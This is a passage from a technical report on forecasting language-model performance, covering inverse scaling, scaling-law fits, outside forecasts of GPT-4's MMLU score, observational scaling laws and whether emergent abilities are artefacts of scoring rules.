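$$0.06 \times 5 - 0.94 \times 50 = -46.70$$

Before this question, the model reads ten worked examples with correct answers. In each, the person either takes a good bet and wins or takes a bad bet and loses, so judging the bet by its odds or by its outcome gives the same correct answer. The two rules give different answers only on the final question.

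Small models scored about 50%, the same as guessing. At around 10²² FLOP of training compute, scores in most model families fell below that. McKenzie and colleagues think the larger models had become good enough to infer a rule from the examples, but inferred the wrong one and applied it consistently. GPT-4 reversed the trend and did well.

GPT-4 certainly beat a forecast that simply extended the falling scores. But Google's PaLM had already done the same thing, as *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) had reported four months before GPT-4's release:

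| PaLM model (parameters) | Score on Hindsight Neglect |
|---|---|
| 1 billion | 46.7% |
| 8 billion | 20.0% |
| 62 billion | 44.8% |
| 540 billion | 88.3% |

A forecaster who had seen only the first two scores would have expected the decline to continue, while one who had seen all four would have expected a model of GPT-4's size to score well. McKenzie and colleagues explain how this U-shape could arise on several of the prize tasks. A small model can do neither the real task nor an easier one that resembles it, a larger model does the easier task, and an even larger one may manage the real task. So simple extrapolation failed to predict GPT-4's result, but explaining that result doesn't require anything unusual about GPT-4.

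RLHF might also have helped on Hindsight Neglect. McKenzie and colleagues could not establish whether the GPT-4 that OpenAI tested on that task had received it. They obtained scores on some other prize tasks for GPT-4 and an early RLHF version. Both versions were nearly perfect on Modus Tollens, a test of logical inference, and Repetitive Algebra, which consists of simple equations with misleading examples. RLHF is therefore an unlikely explanation for those two results.

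Hindsight Neglect is now easy for leading models. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and o4-mini, which reason at length before answering, and found that most of them were nearly perfect on it. Inverse scaling still occurs on other problems. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) found that on 115 of 1,485 problems, models with up to 10 billion parameters beat models with at least 70 billion, by 66.1% to 41.5% on average. The gap is this large partly because the researchers selected the problems on which small models did better.

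### Forecasts that outsiders can check

Other developers have since published forecasts along with the small models behind them. The closest counterpart to OpenAI's loss forecast comes from Marin, a group that trains language models in the open. *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, the page for one model in Marin's Delphi series, describes a forecast, registered in advance, that predicted the final loss of the largest model in the series to within 0.2%. The forecast spanned a factor of 300 in compute, much less than OpenAI's 10,000, but anyone can download the models and repeat the fit.

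Benchmark scores are harder to forecast than loss. In 2024 the usual approach had two steps. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues used it in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (2024) to predict how two large models would score on MMLU and seven other benchmarks. They trained 16 small models with 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, using about 1% of the two large models' combined compute. They first predicted each large model's loss on the correct answers from its number of parameters and training tokens. Then they converted that loss into a score with an S-shaped curve fitted to the small models.

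The forecast MMLU score for a model with 7 billion parameters was 48.4%, and the actual score was 49.0%. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the forecast for the same model was 51.5%, and it scored 61.9%. Two other benchmarks, on which the small models' scores did not rise steadily, had been dropped.

Bhagia and colleagues' MMLU scores are not comparable with GPT-4's 86.4% because the test formats differed. GPT-4 received all four options and chose a letter. Bhagia and colleagues measured which answer text the model assigned the highest probability, because models with fewer than several billion parameters can't handle the lettered format. Forecasting the lettered-format score from small models would need a further step.

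A year later, researchers at Apple argued that the intermediate step does more harm than good, because errors in the predicted loss carry over into the predicted score. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, fitted scores directly to compute:

$$-\log Q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}$$

$Q$ is the score on the whole benchmark. The formula resembles OpenAI's for HumanEval, but it takes the logarithm of the average score instead of the average of the logarithms, so one unsolved problem no longer makes it undefined. Across 12 benchmarks, the average error was about 2 percentage points. Two-step fits to the same models had roughly three times the error of direct fits.

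Bhagia and colleagues had found the opposite for MMLU, where two steps worked better than one. How far each team extrapolated may matter. Krajewski and colleagues predicted models with at most 6.7 times the compute of those in the fit, while Bhagia and colleagues predicted a 13-billion-parameter model with about 200 times the compute of their largest small model. Krajewski's team also ignored scores less than 5 points above guessing, which limits the method to tasks that small models can already do a little.

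The public test most like OpenAI's HumanEval forecast used school maths problems from GSM8K, which require the model to write out an answer. In *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's formula, again with the logarithm of the average, and added a floor. They forecast the performance of Pythia 12B, an open model with 12 billion parameters. The forecasts became reliable only when the fit included models with at least about 1/100 of Pythia 12B's compute, and even then they missed the negative log pass rate by about 10%. In the invented example above, an error of that size would shift a forecast of 67% to as low as 64% or as high as 70%.

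OpenAI's forecast spanned ten times that distance. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest it may have worked because OpenAI sorted the problems by difficulty. Their own test was also demanding because it used only 128 problems, and it used model copies saved partway through training instead of fully trained small models.

The newest method reaches as far as OpenAI's did. van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, worked with the Delphi models, nearly all of which are too weak for GSM8K. Every model below 10²² FLOP solves 2% of the problems or fewer, so there is no trend to extend. The researchers made the problems easier by letting a stronger model, which could see the solution, influence each token that the small model wrote. They then fitted one formula to the scores of all the small models at every level of help. Without the terms for a minimum and maximum score, it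 is

$$\text{score} = \sigma(\beta_1 \log_{10} C + \beta_2 H + \beta_3)$$

$H$ is the amount of help, the three $\beta$s are fitted constants, and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. Extra help raises the score in much the same way as extra compute, so small models' scores with help are evidence of how large models would score without it. Setting $H$ to zero gives the forecast for the real test.

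The largest Delphi model scored 25.9%. The new method predicted that score to within 3 points using models trained with at most 1/1,000 of that model's compute, while a standard fit to the same models was 13 points too low. The method needs several training runs at each size to average out chance differences between runs. With a single run per size, its average error over a range of fits rose from 3.3 to 10.2 points.

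| Forecast | Target | Largest model in the fit, as a share of the target's compute | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, loss on code | GPT-4 | 1/10,000 | "High accuracy", no figure given |
| OpenAI, part of HumanEval | GPT-4 | 1/1,000 | "Very accurate" for the plotted group, no figure given |
| Bhagia and colleagues, MMLU | 7 and 13 billion parameters | About 1/80 and 1/200 | 0.6 and 0.3 points |
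| Bhagia and colleagues, ARC-Challenge | 7 and 13 billion parameters | About 1/80 and 1/200 | 10.4 and 11.1 points |
| Krajewski and colleagues, HumanEval | Up to 17 billion parameters | 1/7 or more | 1.7 points |
| Krajewski and colleagues, GSM8K | Up to 17 billion parameters | 1/7 or more | 5.6 points |
| Schaeffer and colleagues, GSM8K | 12 billion parameters | About 1/100 | About 10% of the negative log pass rate |
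| Marin, loss | 25 billion parameters | 1/300 | 0.2% |
| van Adrichem and colleagues, GSM8K | 25 billion parameters | 1/1,000 | Under 3 points |

### How often such fits fail

These successes come from tasks that suit the methods. The finding that as few as 39% of tasks scale reliably comes from *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, which re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study. On the other 28, scores fell with scale, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, or showed too much noise or no trend at all. (Whether the sudden jumps are real is a separate dispute.)

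The trend can also depend on the details of the experiment. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, one study found that scores rose and fell as models improved, while another study that used some of the same training data found a clean scaling law. The studies differed in the number of answer options, among other things. A good fit on one developer's small models is therefore weak evidence that another developer will be able to predict scores on the same benchmark.

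Some scaling predictions may fail because the small models were badly trained. *Small-Scale Experiments* studied the effect of hyperparameters, the settings a developer chooses before training, such as how strongly each batch of text changes the model. When the researchers tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each model size, they found no usable scaling law for loss. They could see one with 64 combinations, and it was accurate with 256. Small models need this much searching because few settings suit them. About 8% of the combinations came close to the best result for a model with 4 million parameters, compared with 28% for one with 134 million.

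Even well-tuned small models could not reliably predict the loss of vastly larger ones. A law fitted to models with up to 34 million parameters predicted the loss of one with 268 million, but for much larger models, fits to different samples of runs disagreed widely. The main cause was the floor, the constant $c$ in OpenAI's formula, which has little effect on the fit among small models but largely determines the forecast for a very large one. OpenAI's small models were probably far bigger than these, which would have helped. OpenAI's success over a factor of 10,000 is still impressive, but it is hard to assess without knowing how many runs it used.

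When trends are irregular, one option is to predict scores without a fixed formula. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trained a neural network to predict a model's later scores from its earlier ones and its losses on individual tokens. The network's average error on 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for S-shaped curves. Unlike OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4, this method uses results from partway through the model's training.

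Difficult reasoning tests have had the least scrutiny. As late as May 2026, *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* noted that researchers had not tested earlier scaling laws for benchmark scores on graduate-level science or olympiad programming. Van Adrichem and colleagues have since included competition maths and Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of expert knowledge, in their forecasts. Across those tests and GSM8K, hints cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3. For the two harder tests, though, they had to use families of released models, such as Qwen and Gemma, that were not built as a series for forecasting. They therefore could not tell how much of the remaining error came from their method and how much from differences in how the models were trained.

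## Predicting GPT-4's scores from outside

Outsiders had no small models trained like GPT-4, so they could not forecast its scores the way OpenAI did. They had to guess how it was trained and compare it with models from several developers. Stephen McAleese published such a forecast in February 2023, a month before GPT-4's release, with all the numbers needed to check it.

### From a guess about compute to an exam score

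McAleese's post, *GPT-4 Predictions*, first estimates GPT-4's training compute from the hardware OpenAI might have used. It assumes that OpenAI ran between 2,000 and 15,000 A100 chips for one to six months, each doing 160 trillion operations per second. The median estimate was 5.63 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 18 times GPT-3's training compute, and the middle half of the estimates ran from 3.2 to 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

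The next step was to turn compute into loss. McAleese used the formula that Hoffmann and colleagues had published with Chinchilla:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. $E$ is the loss of an ideal predictor, which is above zero because even an ideal predictor can't predict text perfectly. The second term is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters, and the third is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text.

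The formula needs a size and a token count as well as a compute budget. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that GPT-4 would not be much bigger than GPT-3, so McAleese assumed the same 175 billion parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues had found that developers should increase parameters and tokens at about the same rate. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives the reason from the formula: $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are nearly equal, so the best ratio of tokens to parameters hardly changes as compute grows. McAleese settled on 4 trillion tokens, or about 23 per parameter. (This uses only 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three quarters of the median estimate. Spending the rest on more tokens would have raised the final forecast by about 2 points.)

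With the constants from the Chinchilla paper, the loss is

$$1.69 + \frac{406.4}{(175 \times 10^{9})^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{(4 \times 10^{12})^{0.28}} = 1.69 + 0.061 + 0.122 = 1.873$$

GPT-3 had the same number of parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens, which makes the last term 0.251 and the loss 2.002. The predicted improvement therefore came entirely from the additional data.

To get from loss to MMLU, McAleese calculated the loss of five earlier models with the same formula and drew a straight line through their scores:

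$$\text{MMLU score} \approx 459.3 - 203.1 \times L$$

| Model | Calculated loss | Actual MMLU score | Score on the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | 2.134 | 27.3% | 25.9% |
| GPT-3 | 2.002 | 43.9% | 52.6% |
| Gopher | 1.993 | 60.0% | 54.4% |
| Chinchilla | 1.934 | 67.6% | 66.6% |
| PaLM | 1.924 | 69.3% | 68.5% |
| GPT-4 | 1.873 | 86.4% | 78.9% |

The forecast for GPT-4 was 78.9%, which would have beaten the record of 75.2%, held by a fine-tuned version of PaLM. GPT-4 scored 86.4%, 7.5 points above the forecast. In a later review, McAleese gave the forecast as 79.4%.

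The review also judged the forecast of GPT-4's loss to be fairly accurate. OpenAI had not published a comparable loss, so McAleese estimated one from GPT-4's MMLU score, using the line that relates loss to MMLU performance. The estimate was 1.85, close to the forecast of 1.87. Because the estimate was calculated from the MMLU score, it is not an independent check on the loss forecast.

### Whether 7.5 points is a surprise

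McAleese gave no margin of error. The calculations from here to the end of the forecast table below are original to this report and based on McAleese's data.

The five models lie about 6.1 points from the line on average, in the statistical sense of a residual standard deviation. A forecast for a new model is less certain than that, because five points don't fix the line exactly. Its standard error is

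$$6.1 \times \sqrt{1 + \frac{1}{5} + \frac{(x_0 - \bar{x})^2}{\sum (x_i - \bar{x})^2}} = 6.1 \times \sqrt{1 + 0.2 + 0.55} \approx 8.0$$

Here $x_0$ is GPT-4's loss, the $x_i$ are the other models' losses, and $\bar{x}$ is their average. The 0.2 comes from uncertainty about the line's height and the 0.55 from uncertainty about its slope, which matters more the further the forecast is from the data.

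The miss of 7.5 points is therefore slightly less than one standard error. Even if the line were exactly the right method, misses at least this large would happen about two times in five. An 80% interval for the forecast runs from 66% to 92%.

Most of the scatter comes from GPT-3 and Gopher, which have almost the same calculated loss but scored 16 points apart. GPT-3 was one of the models used to draw the line, yet the line misses its score by 8.7 points, more than it misses GPT-4's.

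A better guess about the training removes the miss altogether. Epoch AI's estimate of 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP would fit a model with 280 billion active parameters and 12.5 trillion tokens, which is close to the leaked description of GPT-4. The formula then gives a loss of

$$1.69 + 0.052 + 0.088 = 1.830$$

and the same line gives 87.5%, about a point above GPT-4's actual score. Of the 8.6 points added to the forecast, 6.7 come from the extra tokens and the rest from the extra parameters. On this reckoning, McAleese's method was adequate and the guess about training was wrong.

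That result looks better than it is. The line reaches 100% at a loss of 1.77, well above the formula's floor of 1.69, so it can't be right for very good models, and the forecast of 87.5% is already close to 100%. The line is also based on so few points that leaving out one model, GPT-J, raises the forecast to 93.5%.

The choice of parameter count is also debatable. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their formula to dense models, but GPT-4 was reportedly a mixture of experts. If its performance depended on all 1.8 trillion parameters instead of the 280 billion active ones, the forecast would be 92.5%. The right count is probably between the two.

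Hindsight is also a problem, because anyone who tries several reasonable inputs today already knows what score they are supposed to produce. McAleese had to choose inputs before the score was public, and the better inputs come from a leak that appeared four months after the score did.

### Errors in the loss formula

The published Chinchilla constants do not fit the data they came from. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) found this in *Chinchilla Scaling* by reconstructing 240 of the original training runs from the positions and colours of the dots in a published plot, then fitting the formula again. One cause was rounding, since shortening the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28 made the data term about 13% too large for a typical run. The original fitting program had also stopped before it found the best values, which Hoffmann and colleagues confirmed.

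In the corrected formula, $E$ is 1.8172, $A$ is 482.01, $\alpha$ is 0.3478, $B$ is 2085.43 and $\beta$ is 0.3658. The floor is higher and the benefit of extra text runs out sooner. Using this formula for all five models and GPT-4 gives an MMLU forecast of 73.0% with McAleese's inputs and 79.0% with the later, better-informed ones. GPT-4's actual score is 7.4 points above the 79.0% forecast, although the standard error has grown to nearly 10. So the close match at 87.5% depended partly on a faulty formula.

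Applying even the corrected version to GPT-4 means extrapolating far beyond its data. The original runs had up to about 16 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens. Leaked figures put GPT-4 at more than 17 times as many active parameters and 25 times as many tokens. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested the Chinchilla formula on runs larger than those used to fit it and found that its predictions got worse as the gap in compute widened.

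### The argument about how big the miss was

McAleese's forecast of 79.4% was 7 points below GPT-4's score of 86.4%. In the review, McAleese divided that difference by GPT-4's score, got an error of 8.1%, and called the forecast fairly accurate. Commenters disagreed. The forecast implied that GPT-4 would get about 20% of the questions wrong, but it got only 13.6% wrong, so McAleese had predicted about 50% more errors than it made.

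One commenter gave the example of a forecast of 91% and a result of 99%. McAleese replied that students with those marks would both get an A. A reply to McAleese compared two airline systems whose safety rates differ by only one percentage point. The one that is 99.99999% safe has about one crash a year worldwide, while the one that is 99% safe would have a couple of dozen an hour.

Both calculations are correct, but they treat the two ends of the scale differently. Another commenter suggested log-odds, which treat right and wrong answers alike:

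$$\text{log-odds}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, and the scale has no upper limit. Going from 50% to 58% adds 0.32, while going from 91% to 99% adds 2.28, about seven times as much. This fits the intuition that the last few questions are the hardest to get right. McAleese's prediction was off by 0.50 on this scale, which is more than Chinchilla's lead over Gopher (0.33) and less than Gopher's lead over GPT-3 (0.65).

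How surprising a miss is depends on the forecast's usual error, and the choice of scale affects the result. A straight line fitted to the five models' log-odds gives a forecast of 77.3% with McAleese's inputs. GPT-4's score is 1.9 standard errors above that, compared with 0.9 on the ordinary scale. With the later inputs, the forecast is 83.1%, and GPT-4's score is 0.7 standard errors above it.

Log-odds don't account for guessing on a multiple-choice test, where a model that knows nothing scores 25%. One fix is to rescale the scores so that 25% becomes zero and 100% stays the same, then take log-odds. GPT-J, which scored barely above guessing, then becomes an extreme point and makes the line much steeper. The forecasts become 86.3% with McAleese's inputs, which is almost exactly right, and 93.0% with the better inputs.

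### Predicting scores directly from compute

A forecaster can also leave out the loss and relate scores to compute. Owen did this in 2024, in a study of how predictable benchmark scores are. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, reports that Owen got the most accurate results from an S-shaped curve:

$$\text{score} = \sigma(\beta \log C + \alpha)$$

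Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants, and $\sigma$ is again an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. The formula is equivalent to a straight line in log-odds.

Owen's formula, applied to McAleese's five models, forecasts a score of about 76% for a model trained with 5.63 × 10²⁴ FLOP and about 83% for one trained with 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The range within one standard error of the second forecast is roughly 75% to 89%, which includes GPT-4's score.

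| Method | McAleese's inputs | Later estimate of GPT-4's training |
|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla formula, straight line | 78.9% | 87.5% |
| The same, without GPT-J | 82.9% | 93.5% |
| Corrected loss formula, straight line | 73.0% | 79.0% |
| Chinchilla formula, log-odds | 77.3% | 83.1% |
| Chinchilla formula, log-odds adjusted for guessing | 86.3% | 93.0% |
| Compute alone, log-odds | 76.0% | 83.3% |

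The forecasts based on the later estimate run from 79% to 93.5%, and GPT-4's 86.4% is near the middle. Its MMLU score is therefore no evidence that it did better than its training would predict. The score is also only weak evidence against that claim, because the forecasts are so imprecise that only a very large difference would stand out. With a forecast of 87.5% and a standard error of 9 points, even a perfect score would have been only 1.4 standard errors too high. On the log-odds scale, GPT-4 would have needed about 94% to fall outside a 95% interval.

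Results on other benchmarks were similar. After GPT-4's release, another outsider fitted S-shaped curves to the scores of GPT-3 and PaLM and extended them to 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. GPT-4 scored above the curve on ARC's school science questions and below it on WinoGrande, which tests common sense about pronouns, and DROP, which tests reading and arithmetic. It matched the curve on HellaSwag, a test about everyday events. Its average score was on trend, which the forecaster found slightly disappointing because better training methods and fine-tuning should have raised it above the trend.

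### What human forecasters expected

Some forecasters stated their uncertainty in advance, which makes their misses easier to judge. Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor, had commissioned the 2021 forecast of 63.4% for MMLU. It turned out far too low, so in July 2022, a month before OpenAI finished training GPT-4, Steinhardt registered a personal forecast as a probability distribution.

*AI Forecasting Two Years In* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the actual result, 86.4%, fell at the 66th percentile of Steinhardt's forecast, meaning Steinhardt had given about a one-in-three chance to a score at least that high. Forecasters on the public site Metaculus had expected slightly more progress than Steinhardt had. A comment on Steinhardt's earlier post, *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023*, gives a median of 83%, apparently from Metaculus.

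Forecasters on another platform, Hypermind, did much worse. Their median was 72.5% in July 2022, and the true score fell far outside the range they gave when their forecasts closed in August. Steinhardt said publicly at the time that their median was too low, arguing that combining two existing techniques should already give about 74%.

GPT-4's score astonished one group but seemed unremarkable to another with much the same public information. Steinhardt had also expected most of the gain to come from larger models, and later judged this correct. But these forecasts, like the one from 2021, were about the whole field, so they are little help in estimating what GPT-4's own training should have produced.

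### Predicting one score from others

Owen combined models from different developers, but developers differ in how much capability they get from the same compute. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) accounted for this difference in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. They used about 100 public models and trained none of their own.

1. They collected the scores of 77 base models, from 21 families, on common benchmarks such as MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval. A family is a set of models of different sizes with a similar training recipe, such as Llama 2.
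2. They looked for a few numbers that could summarise each model's scores, using principal component analysis. This technique finds the weighted average of the benchmarks that varies most between models, then the weighted combination that captures most of what is left, and so on. The first component was close to a general average and explained nearly 80% of the variation. The second emphasised maths and coding, and the third programming. Together the three explained about 97%.
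3. They checked how the components relate to compute. Within each family, the first component rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of training compute.
4. They fitted an S-shaped curve from the components to the score on a harder task, using only weaker models, and tested it on stronger ones.

In symbols, the method has two parts:

$$S \approx \theta_f \log C + \nu_f$$

$$\text{score} \approx \sigma(\beta^{\top} S + \alpha)$$

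$S$ is the list of a model's component values. The constants $\theta_f$ and $\nu_f$ are specific to the model's family and describe how well its developer turns compute into capability. $\beta$ and $\alpha$ are specific to the harder task and are the same for every family.

Ruan and colleagues used the second equation to predict GPT-4's scores on AgentBench and AgentBoard, collections of problems in which a model has to act over many steps. They held back the top 10% of models on each benchmark: GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2 on AgentBench, and GPT-4 alone on AgentBoard. They fitted the curve to models no better than GPT-3.5, all of which trailed the held-back models by more than 10%, and it predicted the missing scores accurately. HumanEval had a large weight in both fits, so programming skill seems to matter for acting as an agent.

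The prediction used GPT-4's own scores on seven other benchmarks and needed no information about how OpenAI trained the model. This is convenient, but it means the prediction can't reveal a secret training method that raised all of GPT-4's scores together. Such a method would raise the seven inputs, and therefore the forecast for the agent tasks, so the residual would still be about zero. Any such advantage would be in $\theta_f$ and $\nu_f$, which the forecast does not use.

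The agent result is evidence against a narrower claim, that GPT-4's skill as an agent was out of line with its other abilities. Someone who knew how well it answered exam questions and wrote short programs could have roughly predicted how well it would do as an agent.

The method could in principle help answer the question about training. Ruan and colleagues convert each model's capability into the training compute a Llama 2 model would need to match it. Dividing that figure for GPT-4 by an independent estimate of its actual training compute would show how efficient its training was compared with Llama 2's. The result would be no more reliable than the estimate of GPT-4's compute.

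To avoid choosing a curve that suited only the models they already had, Ruan and colleagues also published their fitted formulas in May 2024 and tested them that September on 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B. The predictions remained accurate on four tasks that earlier researchers had called emergent. Component values also predicted strong models' scores much better than training compute did, as expected if model families differ in how efficiently they use compute.

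Kearns disputes what the components mean. Larger models do better at almost everything, so the first component may mostly reflect size rather than general ability. Kearns built an alternative that treats size and ability as separate quantities and allows for errors in the benchmarks. On a large public collection of scores, this alternative predicted results on benchmarks left out of the fit more accurately than Ruan and colleagues' method did. Kearns also warns that released models are not a fair sample, because companies may hold back models that test badly. If so, scores vary less among released models than among all trained models, and residuals look more unusual than they are.

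By 2026 researchers were predicting scores from other scores on a much larger scale. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, covering fewer than a quarter of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Two numbers per model accounted for more than 90% of the variation on the benchmarks that models shared. When the researchers hid some scores, their method predicted them with a median error of 4.6 points.

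They also tested it on 27 newer models, each time using only models released earlier. The median error was 9.2 points when the method was given one of a new model's scores, 4.8 when it was given five and 2.6 when it was given ten. The error fell partly because every score the method was given counted as a prediction with no error. For a model with 21 published scores, the minimum to qualify, giving the method ten would make almost half the errors zero.

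Zeng and Papailiopoulos compared their method with prompting GPT-5.5 to estimate each missing score from the results of five similar models. GPT-5.5's median error was 4.7 points when they hid the names of the models and benchmarks, and 3.5 points when they showed them. With the names, GPT-5.5 could use a model's reputation or even a memorized copy of the published result, and people who "forecast" GPT-4's scores once those scores are public have the same advantage.

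### What a given amount of compute can achieve

All the forecasts so far predict a typical score. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* instead estimates how high a score developers can reach with a given amount of pre-training compute after post-training. This suits GPT-4, which also had post-training. It is also a stricter test of whether a score is surprising, because a model may beat the average for its compute simply by being well made, but few models beat nearly all the others.

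The researchers used about 5,000 models from public leaderboards and tested another 2,400 themselves. For each of six benchmarks they fitted an S-shaped curve that 98% of models should fall below at any given level of compute. At 10²⁴ FLOP, the curves were at these levels:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Attainable score at 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions | 83% |
| BBH | Varied hard tasks | 70% |
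| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge, in a harder version of MMLU | 56% |
| MATH Level 5 | Competition maths | 54% |
| MuSR | Reasoning over several steps | 54% |
| GPQA | Expert-level science | 42% |

Post-training made far more difference on some benchmarks than on others. On MMLU-Pro, models straight from pre-training were already close to the curve, but on maths and instruction-following they were well below it. Pre-training compute should therefore be a better predictor of GPT-4's MMLU score than of its maths scores.

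To check whether the curves hold over time, the researchers divided leaderboard models into four periods, fitted a curve to each period and tested it on the next. On BBH, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MuSR, the share of newer models below the curve stayed within 2 points of the intended 98%. This is good stability, though up to 4% of newer models could still be above the curve, twice the intended share. On maths the curve kept rising, mainly for models with a lot of compute. Models released up to March 2026 followed the same pattern, and those that beat the old curves did so mainly in maths.

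Improvement looks much larger when models are compared by number of parameters than by training compute. Between the earliest and latest models in the data, the attainable score for a 13-billion-parameter model rose from 3% to 94% on MATH Level 5 and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. Training small models on far more text can raise the MMLU-Pro score this much while the curve for compute hardly moves, because it uses more compute without adding parameters.

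The stable curves suggest that later models are reasonable controls for testing GPT-4 on knowledge questions, but that on maths they would make an older model look worse than it was for its time. But the first of the four periods includes everything released up to June 2024, so the curves cannot show whether other developers could have reached the same scores in 2022.

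## Telling a sudden ability from an effect of the scoring rule

Every forecast so far extends a trend in the scores of weaker models. If those models all score zero, or no better than guessing, there is no trend to extend, and a later model's success will look like a surprise. Sometimes the ability may really be new, but in other cases the weaker models were improving and the test could not detect it.

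### The case for unpredictable abilities

Ganguli and colleagues argued in February 2022 that a model can improve smoothly overall while gaining specific abilities abruptly. Loss is an average over an enormous variety of text, and any one task is a tiny part of that text, so performance on the task can change quickly while the average hardly moves. They compared this to the weather, where seasonal averages are easier to predict than a particular day.

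GPT-3's three-digit addition was one of three examples that Ganguli and colleagues gave. Another was Gopher's performance on MMLU, where every version with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored below 30%, slightly better than guessing, and the version with 280 billion scored 60%. In the third example, a series of Google models wrote programs, and the share that worked rose from 6% to 13% when the number of parameters doubled from 68 to 138 billion. Much larger increases in size before that had produced very small gains. Ganguli and colleagues could not explain when or why such jumps happen, and they worried that harmful abilities might appear in the same way.

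Four months later, Wei and colleagues collected dozens of cases. In practice, they counted an ability as emergent if scores stayed near chance up to some scale and were well above chance at larger scales.

| Task | First model well above chance | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Four- and five-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
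| TruthfulQA | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Word in Context | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

The scale at which an ability appears depends on the model as well as the task. On a similar arithmetic test, Google's LaMDA needed about five times as much compute as GPT-3 before its scores rose sharply. On 14 other tasks, a 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM beat chance while the largest GPT-3 did not, even though the PaLM model was smaller and used less compute. Wei and colleagues suggest better training data and differences in design as possible reasons.

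A steep but continuous rise also looks the same as a sudden one when the tested models are far apart in size. OpenAI had no version of GPT-3 between 13 and 175 billion parameters, and on Word in Context the rise came somewhere between PaLM's 62-billion and 540-billion-parameter versions.

### How a scoring rule can create a jump

Schaeffer and colleagues proposed in 2023 that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Exact match, a common rule, gives a point only if the whole answer is right. Suppose a model gets each token right with probability $p$, independently of the others, and the answer has $L$ tokens. Then

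$$\text{exact-match score} = p^{L} \qquad \text{average number of wrong tokens} = L(1-p)$$

For a ten-token answer, the two measures give very different pictures of the same progress:

| Accuracy per token | Exact-match score | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.7 | 2.8% | 3 |
| 0.8 | 10.7% | 2 |
| 0.9 | 34.9% | 1 |
| 0.99 | 90.4% | 0.1 |

The number of wrong tokens falls steadily from the first row, but the exact-match score barely moves at first and then rises sharply. A small test makes the rise look even more sudden. A model with a true score of 0.1% will get nothing right on 100 questions about nine times out of ten, and so appear unable to do the task at all.

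If the assumptions hold, taking the logarithm reverses the distortion. The loss on a token is $-\ln p$, so $-\ln(p^{L})$ is $L$ times the loss and falls just as smoothly. OpenAI used the logarithm of the pass rate in much the same way in its HumanEval forecast.

Multiple-choice accuracy distorts progress differently. A model gets a full point if it assigns the correct option the highest probability, even by a tiny margin, and no points otherwise, so its probability for the correct option can rise for a long time before the score changes.

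Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on four versions of GPT-3, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied pairs of two-digit numbers and added pairs of four-digit numbers. Under exact match, scores on answers of four or five digits jumped as the models got larger. When the researchers scored the same answers by token edit distance, the number of tokens to insert, delete or replace to correct an answer, the scores improved smoothly. When they generated more questions, every model beat chance even under exact match. This is good evidence that the smaller models had some of the ability, but weaker evidence that it improved smoothly, because they tested no model between 6.7 and 175 billion parameters.

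Schaeffer and colleagues also examined published results from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks contributed by many researchers. Over 92% of the emergent abilities that Wei had listed on BIG-Bench appeared under exact match or multiple-choice accuracy, though that would mean less if most BIG-Bench tasks relied mainly on those two measures. For LaMDA, the jumps under multiple-choice accuracy disappeared when they switched to the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the right answer.

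A few jumps on BIG-Bench will also appear by chance, because at least 220 tasks, about 40 measures and about ten model families make nearly 90,000 combinations.

In their last set of tests, Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately produced jumps in image models, where nobody had reported emergent abilities. One group of networks compressed and reconstructed small photographs, and their average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When the researchers instead counted only the images whose error was below a chosen cutoff, an "emergent" ability appeared. They got similar results by requiring a network to classify several handwritten characters correctly in a row. A scoring rule can therefore produce a jump by itself, though these tests do not show that any particular jump in a language model arose this way. Schaeffer and colleagues say that language models may still have emergent abilities.

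### Why a smoother measure may not be enough

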